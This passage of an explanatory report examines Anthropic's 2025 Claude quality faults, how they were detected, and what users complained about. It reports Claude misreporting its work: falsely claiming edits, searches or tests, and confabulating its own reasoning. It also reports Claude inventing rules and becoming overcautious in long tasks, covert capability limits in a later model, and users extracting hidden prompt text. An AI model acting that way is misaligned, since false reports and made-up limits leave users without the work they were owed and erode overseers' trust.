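It is less clear whether Google has repaired the compiler. In September 2025, Anthropic said it was working with the XLA team on a fix. JAX's *Change log* lists no repair to approximate top-k in the releases from April to September 2026. It does list a fix for a similar error in another operation, which could leave out the smallest number when a program asked for the smallest numbers in a list. Google may have repaired approximate top-k before April 2026, or in the TPU compiler without an entry in JAX's log. Anthropic has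 replaced the operation, so Claude's sampling no longer depends on the repair, but other developers can still use approximate top-k in their own TPU software.

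## Why Anthropic took weeks, and what measurement can catch

Opus 4.1 began returning errors at 14:30 UTC on 4 September 2025. Anthropic announced the problem 21 minutes later, and the error rate was back to normal by 15:15, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude 4.1 Opus* (2025). The same day, Anthropic deployed its fix for the routing error, which had been sending Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers for 30 days.

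Ordinary monitoring counts failed requests and measures response times, so an outage sets off an alarm within minutes. But a misrouted request still produced a fluent answer, and the server reported success. *Failure Atlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) calls such failures "silent" and argues that they persist because nothing flags them. In one of its cases, a server lost parts of users' conversations while reporting success on every request. The catalogue has only five entries and covers software that connects applications to several model providers, but its description of silent failures fits all three of Anthropic's faults.

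### How Anthropic's account changed

Anthropic explained the decline in stages, over almost three weeks.

| Posted (UTC) | What Anthropic announced |
|---|---|
| 29 August, 17:02 | Opus 4.1 gave worse answers from 25 to 28 August. Opus 4 had the same fault, and its rollback was under way |
| 9 September, 00:15 | Two separate bugs, both fixed: one in Sonnet 4, the other in Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 |
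| 12 September, 18:30 and 18:40 | The Haiku 3.5 bug also affected Opus 3. Anthropic had found the root causes and saw no ongoing problems |
| 17 September, 20:38 | Incident closed, with a link to the postmortem on three faults |

IsDown, a service that tracks companies' status pages, preserved the full text of the first notice in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (2025). Anthropic blamed a rollout of its inference stack, the software that runs a trained model to produce answers. It said users might have seen "lower intelligence, malformed responses or issues with tool calling in Claude Code". A tool call is a structured command the model writes for Claude Code to carry out, and one wrong bracket can break it. Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, put the duration at 56.5 hours. He found the notice remarkable because complaints about declining models often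 turn out to be unfounded.

The dates, models and symptoms in the notice match the output corruption in the postmortem, so both almost certainly describe the same fault. If so, the notice explains why the Opus models recovered days before Sonnet 4, which the postmortem does not. Anthropic had rolled back the new software on Opus 4.1 by 28 August and was still rolling it back on Opus 4 the next day. This is a better explanation than an unrelated deployment. This also means that Sonnet 4 kept running the faulty software until 2 September, after Anthropic had removed it from Opus 4.1. Anthropic has not explained the gap. The postmortem also says the fault ended on both Opus models on 28 August, which is hard to reconcile with a rollback of Opus 4 that was unfinished on the afternoon of the 29th.

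Anthropic's notice of 9 September described the routing error and the compiler fault. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, read these as additional to the output corruption on Opus, so all three faults were public by then, although Anthropic had not yet linked the corruption to Sonnet 4. In the same notice, Anthropic said it was still monitoring reports about Opus 4.1. Three days later it saw no ongoing problems. The postmortem lists no fault on Opus 4.1 after 28 August and does not explain what came of those reports.

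Most of the revisions increased the reported extent of the problem. Someone who had read only the first notice would have concluded that Sonnet 4 was fine, although it had the longest-running fault. The exception concerned the compiler fault on Sonnet 4, which Anthropic later called only possible.

### Why Anthropic's own tests missed the faults

Before a change reaches all users, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements. Engineers also try the model by hand and deploy the change to a small "canary" group. Anthropic admits that its evaluations missed the decline users were reporting, and that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

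According to the postmortem, Anthropic took weeks to find the faults partly because Claude can recover from isolated mistakes. Suppose a fault puts a Thai word in the middle of a calculation. Claude may continue in English and still reach the right number. A benchmark that grades only the final number would mark the answer correct, though a user would have noticed the Thai word.

Privacy rules also slowed the investigation. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers had few examples to help them reproduce the faults. Outsiders cannot judge how long a delay this caused. The privacy rules do not explain why the benchmarks missed the faults, since the benchmarks use Anthropic's own questions.

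The faults also overlapped, causing different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, so the reports did not point to a single cause. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change, which had seemed routine. Users' examples later helped it isolate the faults.

As a remedy, Anthropic promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its "true production systems" to catch problems such as the routing error. Its earlier evaluations may therefore have run on test servers, or on production servers without passing through the load balancer. Such evaluations cannot detect misrouting, however many questions they contain.

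The delays also varied in length. Anthropic fixed the output corruption on Sonnet 4 after eight days and the compiler fault on Haiku 3.5 after nine or ten. Only the routing error lasted a month, and for most of that time Anthropic had not begun to investigate. It started in late August, when the share of misrouted requests was still 0.8% or had just begun to rise.

### How many questions a benchmark would need

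A rough calculation shows how hard it is to notice a fault that affects 0.8% of requests. The accuracy figures here are hypothetical, because Anthropic has never published how much worse the affected answers were. Suppose Sonnet 4 normally answers 80% of a benchmark's questions correctly, but only 60% of those sent to the wrong server. If 0.8% of the questions are sent there, average accuracy falls by 0.008 × 20 = 0.16 percentage points, from 80% to 79.84%.

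Suppose a tester compares one group of questions answered before the fault with another answered during it. The number of questions needed in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the normal accuracy (0.80) and d is the drop (0.0016). The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% of tests in which nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real drop.

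| Share of requests affected | Drop in average accuracy | Questions per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18% (peak on Bedrock) | 0.036 points | 19.4 million |
| 0.8% (most of August) | 0.16 points | 980,000 |
| 16% (worst hour) | 3.2 points | 2,450 |
| 100% (questions sent straight to a faulty server) | 20 points | 63 |

The number of questions needed grows with the square of the precision required. The drop at the peak is 20 times as large as in most of August, so the test needs a 400th of the questions. (The formula assumes both groups vary equally. A more exact version gives about 2,590 in the third row and 78 in the last.) If misrouting a request lowered accuracy by only 5 points instead of 20, every figure in the last column would be 16 times as high.

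On these assumptions, no ordinary benchmark would have revealed the routing error before 29 August. After that date, a large one could have, if its questions passed through the load balancer while the share of misrouted requests was near its peak.

The last row suggests a much smaller test. Anthropic knows which servers have which configuration, so it could have sent the same short questions to a standard server and a long-context server. Fewer than a hundred questions per group would have shown a 20-point difference. Counting the short requests that arrived at long-context servers could also have revealed the fault without grading any answers, even though average quality barely changed. Anthropic later published the share of these requests, so it presumably had the necessary records.

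The same calculation is not possible for the output corruption or the compiler fault, because Anthropic has not published how many requests they affected. Both came from changes to the software on TPU servers, so Anthropic could have compared the old and new versions directly before deployment. That comparison could have caught the compiler fault only at the batch sizes where the bug appeared.

### Asking the same questions twice

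A tester needs many fewer questions if both versions of a model get the same ones. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, all at Amazon, 2026) adapts the statistician Quinn McNemar's 1947 test to check whether a change that makes a model cheaper to run has also made it worse.

The test counts only the "flips", the questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. If the new version is as good as the old, a flip is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Suppose the old version was right in 65 of 100 flips. A fair coin gives 65 or more heads in 100 tosses only about 0.2% of the time, so the new version is probably worse.

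Kübler and colleagues tried this on several open models with about 25,000 questions. They first made changes that should not affect quality, such as running the same model again or moving it to another type of GPU. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of the questions flipped anyway because of rounding differences. The test correctly detected no drop in quality, since the flips went both ways in nearly equal numbers.

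They then compressed the numbers that the server stores and uses while generating text. On an 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell by 0.79 points. According to the test, chance alone would produce a drop that large about 2 times in 100,000. On a 70-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell by 0.29 points, and two of the three versions of the test flagged the drop at the 5% level.

Kübler and colleagues found what was probably a serving fault. A compressed version of the 70-billion-parameter model scored 17.7%, compared with 57.2% for the original. The loss was much less severe when they spot-checked the model in a different serving program, and they suspect a bug in vLLM, the serving program they had used for the main test. Detecting a fault this large takes little statistical analysis when it affects every request.

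The paper also gives a formula for the test's chance of detecting a drop. Rearranged for the same 80% chance, it gives the number of questions as:

N = (1.645 + 0.84)² × f / d²

where f is the share of questions that flip and d is again the drop. The 1.645 replaces 1.96 because the test looks only for a decline, not for any difference. With flips between 1.3% and 2.8%, the drop of 0.16 points takes roughly 30,000 to 70,000 questions instead of 980,000. At the 16% peak, a few hundred would be enough.

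These savings depend on a temperature of 0, at which answers vary little from run to run. On one benchmark, a temperature of 0.3 made about 20% of answers flip each time. At that rate, the 0.8% case would take about 480,000 questions. Leaving out questions that never flip shortens the test and loses little information. Of the benchmark's 12,032 questions, 5,604 never flipped in ten runs. Without them, the test still caught 1,662 of the 1,864 flips that the compression caused.

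Of the faults of August 2025, this test is best suited to the output corruption and the compiler fault, because Anthropic had an old version and a new one to compare. By running it on production servers with realistic batch sizes, Anthropic might have stopped either change before it reached users. But the test starts from graded answers, so it would have missed any slip that Claude recovered from. Detecting the routing error during most of August would still have taken tens of thousands of questions, unless Anthropic had compared the two kinds of servers directly.

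### Watching an API for any change at all

Outsiders cannot choose which server answers them, and they have to pay for every question. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that DailyBench tried to run benchmarks on five model services every day but stopped after 40 days because of the cost. A later project, which runs programming tasks through Claude Code each day, began in response to Anthropic's postmortem, according to Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*. Such daily tests are necessarily small. With 50 tasks a day and a normal success rate of 80%, comparing one day with another would reliably reveal only drops of about 25 percentage points or more.

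Chauvin and colleagues take a cheaper approach. They look for any change in the model's output rather than measuring its quality, using "border inputs", which are prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely next token. At temperature 0, the server normally returns the same token every time, but with a border input it returns sometimes one of the tied tokens and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model or its software can break the tie, after which only one of them appears. They prove that as the temperature approaches 0, border inputs become extremely sensitive to small changes, while prompts with one clearly most likely token become useless for detecting them.

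To find border inputs, the program sends many very short prompts three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer. It then samples each of these 50 times to record the normal mix of answers. For each later check, it sends five of the prompts three times each, 15 requests in total, and reads only the first token of each answer.

The researchers made small changes to the weights of nine open models and tested how well each method could tell changed models from unchanged ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their method scored 0.90. Hourly checks would cost $2.20 a year at prices for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The best rival that also used only the output text scored 0.88 and would cost $67 a year.

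The researchers also looked for border inputs on 131 commercial services and found them on more than three quarters. In a separate trial, they monitored 53 services once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. The provider's public change log confirmed one of these changes, the replacement of a model from the company Mistral with a different one. The researchers excluded services with an average price above $0.50 per million tokens. That ruled out Sonnet 4, which cost $3 per million tokens for input alone.

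Chauvin and colleagues cite the Anthropic incident as a reason for monitoring of this kind, but their method would probably have missed the routing error. It is designed to detect a change to the whole service, while this fault affected a small share of requests. If a border input normally produced two tokens equally often, and a long-context server always produced the first, the split would have moved from 50/50 to 58/42 at the peak, when the fault affected 16% of requests. For most of August, it would have been 50.4/49.6. In their monitoring trial, they counted a change only when a much larger shift, half of the total probability, lasted at least four days.

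The method had a better chance of catching the compiler fault. Rounding creates many of the ties the method relies on, and Anthropic's new sampling code of 26 August changed how the software handled rounding. That change could have broken ties on every TPU server, even for requests the bug did not harm. If so, an outside monitor might have raised an alarm that day, although answers from Anthropic's other hardware would have weakened the signal. This reasoning is weaker for the output corruption, because Anthropic has not disclosed how the misconfigured optimisation affected ordinary requests.

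Such an alarm would show only that something had changed, and it would have gone off even if the new code had worked perfectly. In its first notice, Anthropic said that it often changes its systems to make them more efficient, so a monitor this sensitive could raise many alarms about harmless updates. An alarm would be more useful as a trigger for a larger quality test than as evidence of a decline.

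### Finding the cause once someone suspects a fault

Engineers who know that answers have become worse still have to find the error. *EKKA* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that searches for the cause of silent errors in vLLM and SGLang, two open-source serving programs. In one example, Google's Gemma 3 model solved a word problem about a sandwich order in a trusted program, correctly arriving at $29. In a faulty version of vLLM, it copied the first steps correctly, then added 15 + 15 + 15 and ended at $100. There was no error message, and the developers spent months on wrong explanations. The cause was a setting that limits how far back in the text the model looks. The software had applied it to every layer, when it belonged only in some.

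Ekka compares the faulty program with a trusted one that runs the same model. AI agents first work out which parts of the two programs correspond, then write code to convert the activations into the same format. For each part, Ekka calculates an error ratio:

R = (difference between the suspect program and a high-precision run) / (difference between the trusted program and that same run)

The ratio stays near 1 when the suspect program is correct, because the trusted program also rounds its numbers. In the paper's measurements, the ratio stayed below about 1.4 for 99% of correct parts and ranged from 3.1 to more than 1,000 for faulty parts. Ekka looks for the first part where the ratio rises above 1.5 and stays high.

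In tests on 17 known errors, it listed the faulty part among its top three candidates in 80% of attempts, and in 88% of cases when it had five attempts. A diagnosis cost about $30. It also found four new errors when used on unsolved bug reports, and the developers confirmed them. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a Claude model can help find a serving fault when it has the code and the recorded activations of both programs.

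Ekka would not have given Anthropic an earlier warning, because someone has to suspect a fault before running it. Gu and colleagues say it is less suited to errors in how a system coordinates its work, and misrouting was an error of that kind. Ekka would be better suited to the output corruption if engineers could reproduce it reliably and the faulty optimisation acted inside the model.

Ekka would have had difficulty finding the compiler fault, because it mainly compares the model's layers and the error occurred after they had finished. Ekka also has to record intermediate results, and doing so might have hidden the bug, just as Anthropic's debugging tools could. Only Anthropic could have used Ekka here, because it needs the model's weights and the serving code.

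### What outsiders can check

The dates of the notices and the launch dates that fit the start of the misrouting are public. Anyone with a TPU and the right version of the compiler could also run the postmortem's two short test programs. Reproducing the bug with the approximate top-k program would confirm that the compiler had it in 2025, but not that it affected Haiku 3.5, which depends on Anthropic's own software and settings.

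Anthropic is the only source for the extent of the damage, including the 0.8% and 16% shares, the 30% of Claude Code users, the list of affected models and the conclusion that there were exactly three faults. Even a complete outside record of Claude's answers from August could not confirm the shares, because the answers do not show which server produced them.

The same is true of Anthropic's statement that it never reduces quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load". The wording became firmer over the three weeks. On 29 August, Anthropic wrote that its "intention is always to retain the same model response quality". On 9 September, it said that it never intentionally degrades quality. In the postmortem, it dropped the word "intentionally" and attributed the reported problems to "infrastructure bugs alone".

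Outsiders could test part of this claim by comparing Claude's accuracy at busy hours with its accuracy at night. If Anthropic used a cheaper, weaker configuration at busy hours, accuracy should be lower then. By the earlier formula, detecting a 2-point gap would take about 6,300 questions at each time of day. Finding no gap would make a large and regular reduction unlikely, though it could not exclude a small or occasional one. Even a clear gap would not prove that Anthropic lowered quality on purpose, because the compiler bug depended on the batch size, so quality on the affected servers may have varied with demand without anyone at Anthropic intending it.

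Two of the faults arose in software meant to make the servers faster, so cost was still a factor. This is consistent with Anthropic's denial, which covers only deliberate reductions in quality. The denial is plausible because Anthropic described specific bugs in unusual detail and deliberate throttling would not explain Thai words in English answers, but no outside auditor has confirmed it.

### What Anthropic promised to change

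The postmortem lists several changes, some of which Anthropic had already made.

| Change | Status on 17 September 2025 |
|---|---|
| Evaluations that better distinguish working from broken implementations | Developed, with further improvements to come |
| Continuous quality evaluations on production systems | Promised |
| Tools for investigating users' reports without weakening privacy | Promised |
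| Tests for unexpected characters before deployment | Added |
| Exact top-k in place of approximate top-k, with more operations in fp32 | Deployed |

Anthropic also asked users to keep reporting bad answers through the /bug command in Claude Code or the thumbs-down button in its apps, and invited researchers to share their own ways to measure quality. It set no deadlines for the promised changes and did not say how small a decline the new evaluations could detect.

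The evaluations of broken implementations are probably the most valuable item, because directly comparing two servers takes few questions. Continuous evaluation in production would have helped at the 16% peak, but for most of August it would have had the same problem as any other benchmark, unless Anthropic also recorded which server answered each question and compared the groups.

None of these measures guarantees that Anthropic will notice a fault in the software around the model. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that six weeks of complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026 had three causes in that product. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* states that the API was unaffected.

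## What users reported and what they blamed

In early August 2025, some users began complaining about a decline in Claude's quality that Anthropic's tests had missed. Complaints multiplied on Reddit, X and YouTube toward the end of the month, many of them from programmers. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms technical bugs after weeks of complaints* quotes a Reddit user who found Claude "significantly dumber" and said it had "ignored its own plan and messed up the code". Others said that Claude had begun to "lie about the changes it made to code", or that it didn't call the methods it was supposed to test. The Decoder's own developers had also noticed problems.

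Users gave more detail in a Hacker News discussion from about 9 September. One commenter, mh-, often asked Claude to search the web for a software component and link to its code. Sonnet 4 used to give a good answer at least 80% of the time, by mh-'s estimate, but now even Opus 4.1 frequently skipped the search and invented a component. Claude sometimes claimed to have searched when mh- could see that it had not. Another commenter, data-ottawa, had for months used a tool that gives Claude the layout of database tables. In early August, Claude stopped using the tool unless the request mentioned it. A month later, Sonnet fetched the correct layout and then added columns that were not in it. A third, actsasbuffoon, regularly saw Claude try a fix that failed, undo it, and then say that everything was working.

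Anthropic reported the most distinctive symptom, Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer, but no user quoted in The Decoder mentioned it.

### Which complaints fit which fault

A complaint matches a fault only if the symptom, the model and the date all fit, and in many complaints the model and date do not.

| Complaint | Fault that could have caused it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign characters or obvious syntax errors | Output corruption | Only from 25 August to 2 September, and only on the Claude API |
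| Malformed tool calls | Output corruption or compiler fault | Models also make such errors without a fault |
| Ignored plans, worse code | Any of the three | Too general to point to one fault |
| Skipped searches and invented components on Opus 4.1 | Output corruption | Lasted four days on this model, but the user described several weeks |
| Invented columns on Sonnet, about 9 September | Routing error | Only if the corrected routing had not yet reached that user |
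| Typing errors on Opus 4.1, early September | None | The symptom fits a fault in drawing tokens, but the dates do not |
| False claims that an edit had worked | Any of the three, or none | Common without a fault |
| Long pauses and slow answers | None | The postmortem covers quality, not speed |

The typing errors are the hardest reports to reconcile with Anthropic's account. The commenter idonotknowwhy reported that Opus 4.1 made two "typos" in the first days of September, and had never seen a model like it do that. A wrong token in the middle of a word would look like a typo. But according to the postmortem, Opus 4.1 had recovered by 28 August and never had the compiler fault. The commenter may have misremembered the date, or there may have been a fault that Anthropic did not list. The typos may also have been chance, because correctly working software occasionally draws an unlikely token.

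A blog post of 9 September, *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late*, has a similar problem. Its author gave Opus 4.1 a 7,000-word document, and the model lost track of it after 2,000 words and began to contradict itself. The document was roughly 12,000 tokens, about 6% of the standard context window. The routing error affected only Sonnet 4, although the symptom sounds like a positional problem that misrouted requests might have had.

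False claims about edits are weak evidence of any serving fault. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two later models lists a case in which Claude said it had tested work end to end when it had not. A fault could still have contributed in 2025. If one bad token breaks the command that edits a file, the file stays unchanged, and Claude's next message may describe the edit as done. The Hacker News commenter jononor suspected the interface instead, because the changes were missing although Claude wrote as if it had made them. The postmortem lists no fault in the interface.

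### Throttling and compression

Many users suspected that Anthropic was making Claude worse on purpose to save computing power. The blog post of 9 September tied the decline to new usage limits for Claude Code that took effect on 28 August. Its author thought that Anthropic had either rushed out the limits and broken something, or lowered the quality to manage load and "then lied about it".

The postmortem does not mention the limits, but its dates count against the first version of this theory. All three faults began before 28 August, the routing error 23 days before. But the load-balancing change that multiplied the misrouted requests came on 29 August, a day after the limits, so customers who noticed worse answers then had good reason to connect the two.

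Others suspected that Anthropic had quietly replaced Claude with a "quantized" version, which stores its numbers with fewer bits and costs less to run. Nothing in the postmortem supports this. The history of the compiler fault did involve number formats, but the problem was that two steps used different ones, not that Anthropic had compressed the model. Users who blamed a cost-saving measure were fairly close to the truth, since one optimisation for speed caused the output corruption and another contained the compiler bug. But if Anthropic's account is correct, they were wrong to assume that it had knowingly accepted worse answers in return.

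Willison read Anthropic's statement of 9 September, that it never intentionally degrades quality, as a direct reply to these accusations. On Hacker News, kiratp pointed out that Anthropic could compress the intermediate results that a server stores during a conversation, or compress the model in a way that left its own test scores unchanged, and still truthfully say that it had not intended any harm. He suspected this because Anthropic served more and more requests while its hardware grew slowly, so "something has to give".

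That argument is suggestive but incomplete, because better software can also serve more requests from the same chips without any loss of quality. The postmortem's firmer denial does not quite answer kiratp either, because it covers only reductions in quality due to demand or time of day, not a permanent efficiency measure that Anthropic believed to be harmless. His explanation remains possible, but no one has produced evidence for it.

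### Long conversations, growing code and rising expectations

Some people blamed users' own habits. One proposed cause was "context rot", the tendency of models to do worse as a conversation gets longer. Users can fill a context window without noticing. According to data-ottawa, 270 lines of database code take about 2,500 tokens, and the Claude app seemed to keep every revision of a document in the conversation. A 1,000-line program would then use about 100,000 tokens after ten revisions, half of the standard window.

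Context rot probably accounted for some of the complaints, as it would have in any other month, though the postmortem does not mention it. It is hard for a user to tell apart from the routing error, because in both cases a conversation goes wrong and stays wrong, and starting a new one helps. The new conversation helps with context rot because it is short, and with sticky routing because the load balancer will probably choose a different server. A user who found that this remedy worked would naturally have blamed the length of the old conversation. The best clue to the routing error would have been a conversation that was bad from its first message.

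Another explanation was that users' programs had grown more complicated, so Claude now faced harder tasks. The commenter mordymoop made a related argument about expectations. People are impressed when a new model solves problems the old one could not, and they forgive its failures. After a few months they give it harder work and notice every mistake. Mordymoop advised anyone who doubted this to look at their own code from six months earlier.

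Increasingly complicated codebases and rising expectations could explain a slow decline, but not the spike in complaints on 29 August, because thousands of codebases do not become too complicated on the same day and expectations do not jump overnight. Complaints from early August are harder to attribute, because the routing error was then the only fault and was still rare.

### How honest users came to disagree

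People whose Claude worked well also doubted the complaints. Both sides could be reporting accurately. Suppose ten people each have one conversation with Sonnet 4 at the worst hour, when 16% of requests went to the wrong servers, and the first message determines the server for the whole conversation. The chance that all ten get a correct server is 0.84^10, or about 17%, and the chance that all ten get a wrong one is practically zero. So in about 83% of such groups, at least one person has a bad conversation and at least one has a good one.

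At the earlier rate of 0.8%, only about 8% of groups of ten would include an affected person. In a group of 100, the chance rises to 55%, but that person would typically have 99 others to contradict them. If a sceptic then tried the same prompt, the load balancer would almost certainly send it to a correct server, and the normal answer could make a true report look false. Even at the peak, about five out of six such attempts would have failed to reproduce the problem.

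Differences between platforms and models added to the confusion. After the postmortem appeared, the Hacker News commenter extr, who used Claude Code through an employer, wrote that the tiny share of misrouted requests on Google's Vertex AI matched their experience. Someone who used only Haiku 3.5 could have been affected by the compiler fault but not the other two. Because users referred to all of these as "Claude", reports about different platforms and models seemed to be about the same thing. Anthropic describes the reports as "confusing and contradictory".

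### The complaints of 2024

Anthropic had faced similar complaints in August 2024, when a Reddit post claiming that "Claude absolutely got dumbed down recently" drew wide agreement. According to The Decoder's *Users claim Claude AI is getting dumber, Anthropic says it's not*, the poster said that Claude now forgot tasks quickly and struggled with basic code. Alex Albert of Anthropic replied that an investigation "does not show any widespread issues" and that the company had not changed the Claude 3.5 Sonnet model or the software that ran it. Anthropic had also denied a similar decline in April 2024. Users of OpenAI's GPT-4 made the same accusation in 2023, and OpenAI also denied making major changes.

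No one has shown that any of these earlier declines was real. The Decoder suggested that users get used to a model and come to expect too much, and that answers vary by chance. In its experience, a reliable prompt sometimes gave a poor result, but trying again usually fixed it. This history is the background to Willison's remark that such complaints often prove unfounded.

The events of 2025 make the 2024 denial somewhat less reassuring. A fault affecting 0.8% of requests is not "widespread", and Anthropic's evaluations could not have detected one that small. If the company used similar evaluations in 2024, it could have investigated in good faith and missed a real problem. Albert's other statement, that Anthropic had changed nothing in the software, is stronger evidence. If it was true, no faulty update could have caused a decline, though a fault that depended on load could still have appeared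 as traffic grew.

### What a complaint is worth

People complain about models whether or not there is a fault, so a sudden increase in complaints is better evidence of a fault than complaints alone. Suppose that 100,000 people use a model each day and 1,000 of them complain for ordinary reasons. If 0.8% of users get a bad conversation and a tenth of those complain, there are 80 more complaints, an increase that a single popular Reddit post might also cause. If 16% get a bad conversation, there are 1,600 more, for a total of 2,600. These figures are invented, but they fit Anthropic's account. The company found the reports of early August hard to distinguish from normal variation and opened an investigation when they became more frequent and persistent.

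Hacker News readers argued over the same problem. The commenter dingnuts blamed psychological bias, saying that people remember a model's early successes and forget its failures. Uehreka objected that this is very hard to disprove and that "sometimes we just need to not be sure". Ewoodrich answered that a few commenters out of hundreds of thousands of developers are not a meaningful sample. Ewoodrich was right that so few reports cannot establish how many people were affected, but a single answer with a Thai greeting in the middle is enough reason to look for a fault.

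The most useful complaints described a task the user had done many times. Data-ottawa's database task had worked daily for months with little supervision, so rising expectations are a less likely explanation. Mh- offered to send Anthropic links to dozens of conversations. A fair sample of 30 to 40 answers from before the decline and as many from after would have been enough to show a fall from 80% good answers to 50%. But the 80% figure came from memory, and people tend to save the conversations that went wrong.

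A method from idonotknowwhy doesn't rely on users' memory of earlier answers. A user reopens a month-old conversation and has the model answer the same message again. The text is identical, so neither a longer conversation nor a harder task can explain a worse answer. A single repetition proves little because answers vary by chance, and a change in the app's hidden instructions could also affect the result. Few users seem to have tried this systematically.

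Anthropic told The Decoder in early September that user feedback "across multiple channels" had helped it identify the faults and decide which to deal with first. In the postmortem, it credited reports of specific changes, examples of odd behaviour and patterns across different uses. General complaints that Claude had become stupid may have shown that something was wrong, but engineers could not have traced a fault from them.

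### How people received the postmortem

The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* concluded that the postmortem "confirms that users were right". They were right about the general decline, but this does not mean that each complaint was justified, still less that they were right about the motive. Mh-, for example, had used neither Sonnet 4 nor Haiku 3.5 during the weeks in question, and most of the problems that mh- described remain unexplained.

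Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, welcomed the amount of detail in the postmortem but noted that the company's reputation for reliable service had "taken a notable hit". He had not realized how much the three kinds of hardware complicated matters. InfoQ found the same point in developers' reactions. Other readers questioned parts of the account, such as the unexplained weakness of the long-context servers and the quality of Anthropic's compiler tests.

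The blogger who posted angrily on 9 September had demanded exact causes, routing percentages and the times of the fixes. The postmortem supplied much of this eight days later, but it did not offer the refunds or the public quality dashboard he also wanted. He had accused Anthropic of staying silent until Sam Altman, the head of its competitor OpenAI, drew attention to the complaints on social media. This was partly unfair, since Anthropic had admitted the fault on its Opus models on 29 August, though not the faults on Sonnet 4.

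In 2026, users again suspected Anthropic of making Claude worse on purpose, and in one documented case it had deliberately limited a model. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with hidden limits on its usefulness for developing advanced language models. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quoted the original system card, which said the limits would "not be visible to the user" and would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The methods included altering the user's prompt and steering the model's activations. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that a backlash began within hours and that Anthropic apologised. In a statement quoted in Willison (2026), *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, the company said that visible limits take longer to make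 robust because people can probe them. Anthropic confirms in the revised system card that it replaced the original limits, and that its apps now pass such requests to an Opus model and notify the user. Unlike the faults of 2025, this was a deliberate policy that Anthropic had disclosed, though only in a 319-page document. It makes later suspicions harder to dismiss, but it is not evidence of throttling in 2025. In November 2026, users accused Claude of sabotaging their work, and Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work* (2026) reported the company's denial. According to Realtid's *Användare hävdar att Claude försöker sabotera*, a Swedish account based on TechCrunch's reporting, Anthropic said that it had limited some AI-research abilities in Fable 5.2 but had not trained the model to spoil anyone's work. It also said that Claude sometimes becomes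 too cautious in long tasks and sticks to rules it has made up. Pietro Schirano, a startup founder who was among the accusers, said that Claude admitted its mistakes when he confronted it but could not explain why they had happened.

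## What Claude said about its own worse answers

Some people who noticed the decline in summer 2025 probably asked Claude what was wrong, but none of the complaints described above quotes its answer. A reply pasted on a forum would be weak evidence anyway. Someone who asks "Why have you become so lazy?" has already suggested an answer, and readers can't see how Claude would have answered a neutral question. They also can't tell whether a fault affected that conversation. Better-documented cases come from spring 2026, when users again complained about Claude Code and one of them had Claude analyse the logs.

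### What Claude's instructions could tell it

The system prompt is one place where Claude could learn about its own situation. Anthropic publishes the prompts for its chat apps. Willison (2026) calls it the only major AI lab to do so and notes that the archive goes back to July 2024, so the archive should show what Claude's instructions in August 2025 contained about unhappy users or Anthropic's service.

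These prompts could not have helped Claude diagnose the faults. A published prompt applies to everyone who uses a given model in the apps, so it cannot identify which server received a particular conversation. The prompts from early August could not have described the faults, because Anthropic started investigating only late that month. An instruction about unhappy users might change how Claude responds to a complaint, but would not give Claude information about the cause.

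The published prompts are also only part of what Claude reads. Developers write their own, and Claude Code has separate instructions. In the Hacker News discussion where mh- complained about skipped searches, another commenter, idonotknowwhy, claimed that Anthropic sometimes inserted hidden text into conversations, such as a reminder about copyright when a user asked for a story based on someone else's work. The commenter said users had got Claude to repeat the text through the API until Anthropic apparently blocked the trick. If this is true, Claude could report the hidden instruction because it was in the context window.

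### A wrong explanation with no fault present

Claude can misdescribe its own work even when it is working normally. Anthropic's interpretability researchers, who trace the computation inside a model, published an example in March 2025. They had Claude 3.5 Haiku add 36 and 59 and found two calculations running in parallel. One estimated the rough size of the sum, and the other worked out its last digit, which is 5 because 6 + 9 = 15. Together they give 95, the only number in the nineties that ends in 5.

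When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in school, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. That method also gives 95, but the model hadn't used it. The researchers suggested that a model learns to explain arithmetic from explanations people have written, but has to find its own way of doing it during training. A plausible explanation not based on knowledge of the real cause is called a confabulation.

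This shows that an explanation can sound right, and even lead to the right answer, without describing what the model did. The researchers could find the discrepancy only because they had access to the model's activations, which users do not have. The finding covers one kind of calculation in one small model, so it does not show that all of Claude's explanations are wrong.

### Claude Opus 4.6 analyses a user's logs

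In early April 2026, Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chipmaker AMD, filed issue 42796 on Claude Code's public issue tracker. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* takes its title from her verdict and quotes her saying that every senior engineer on her team had similar experiences. Ben Vanik provided the data analysis and also posted it separately in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the text from his Claude Code logs.

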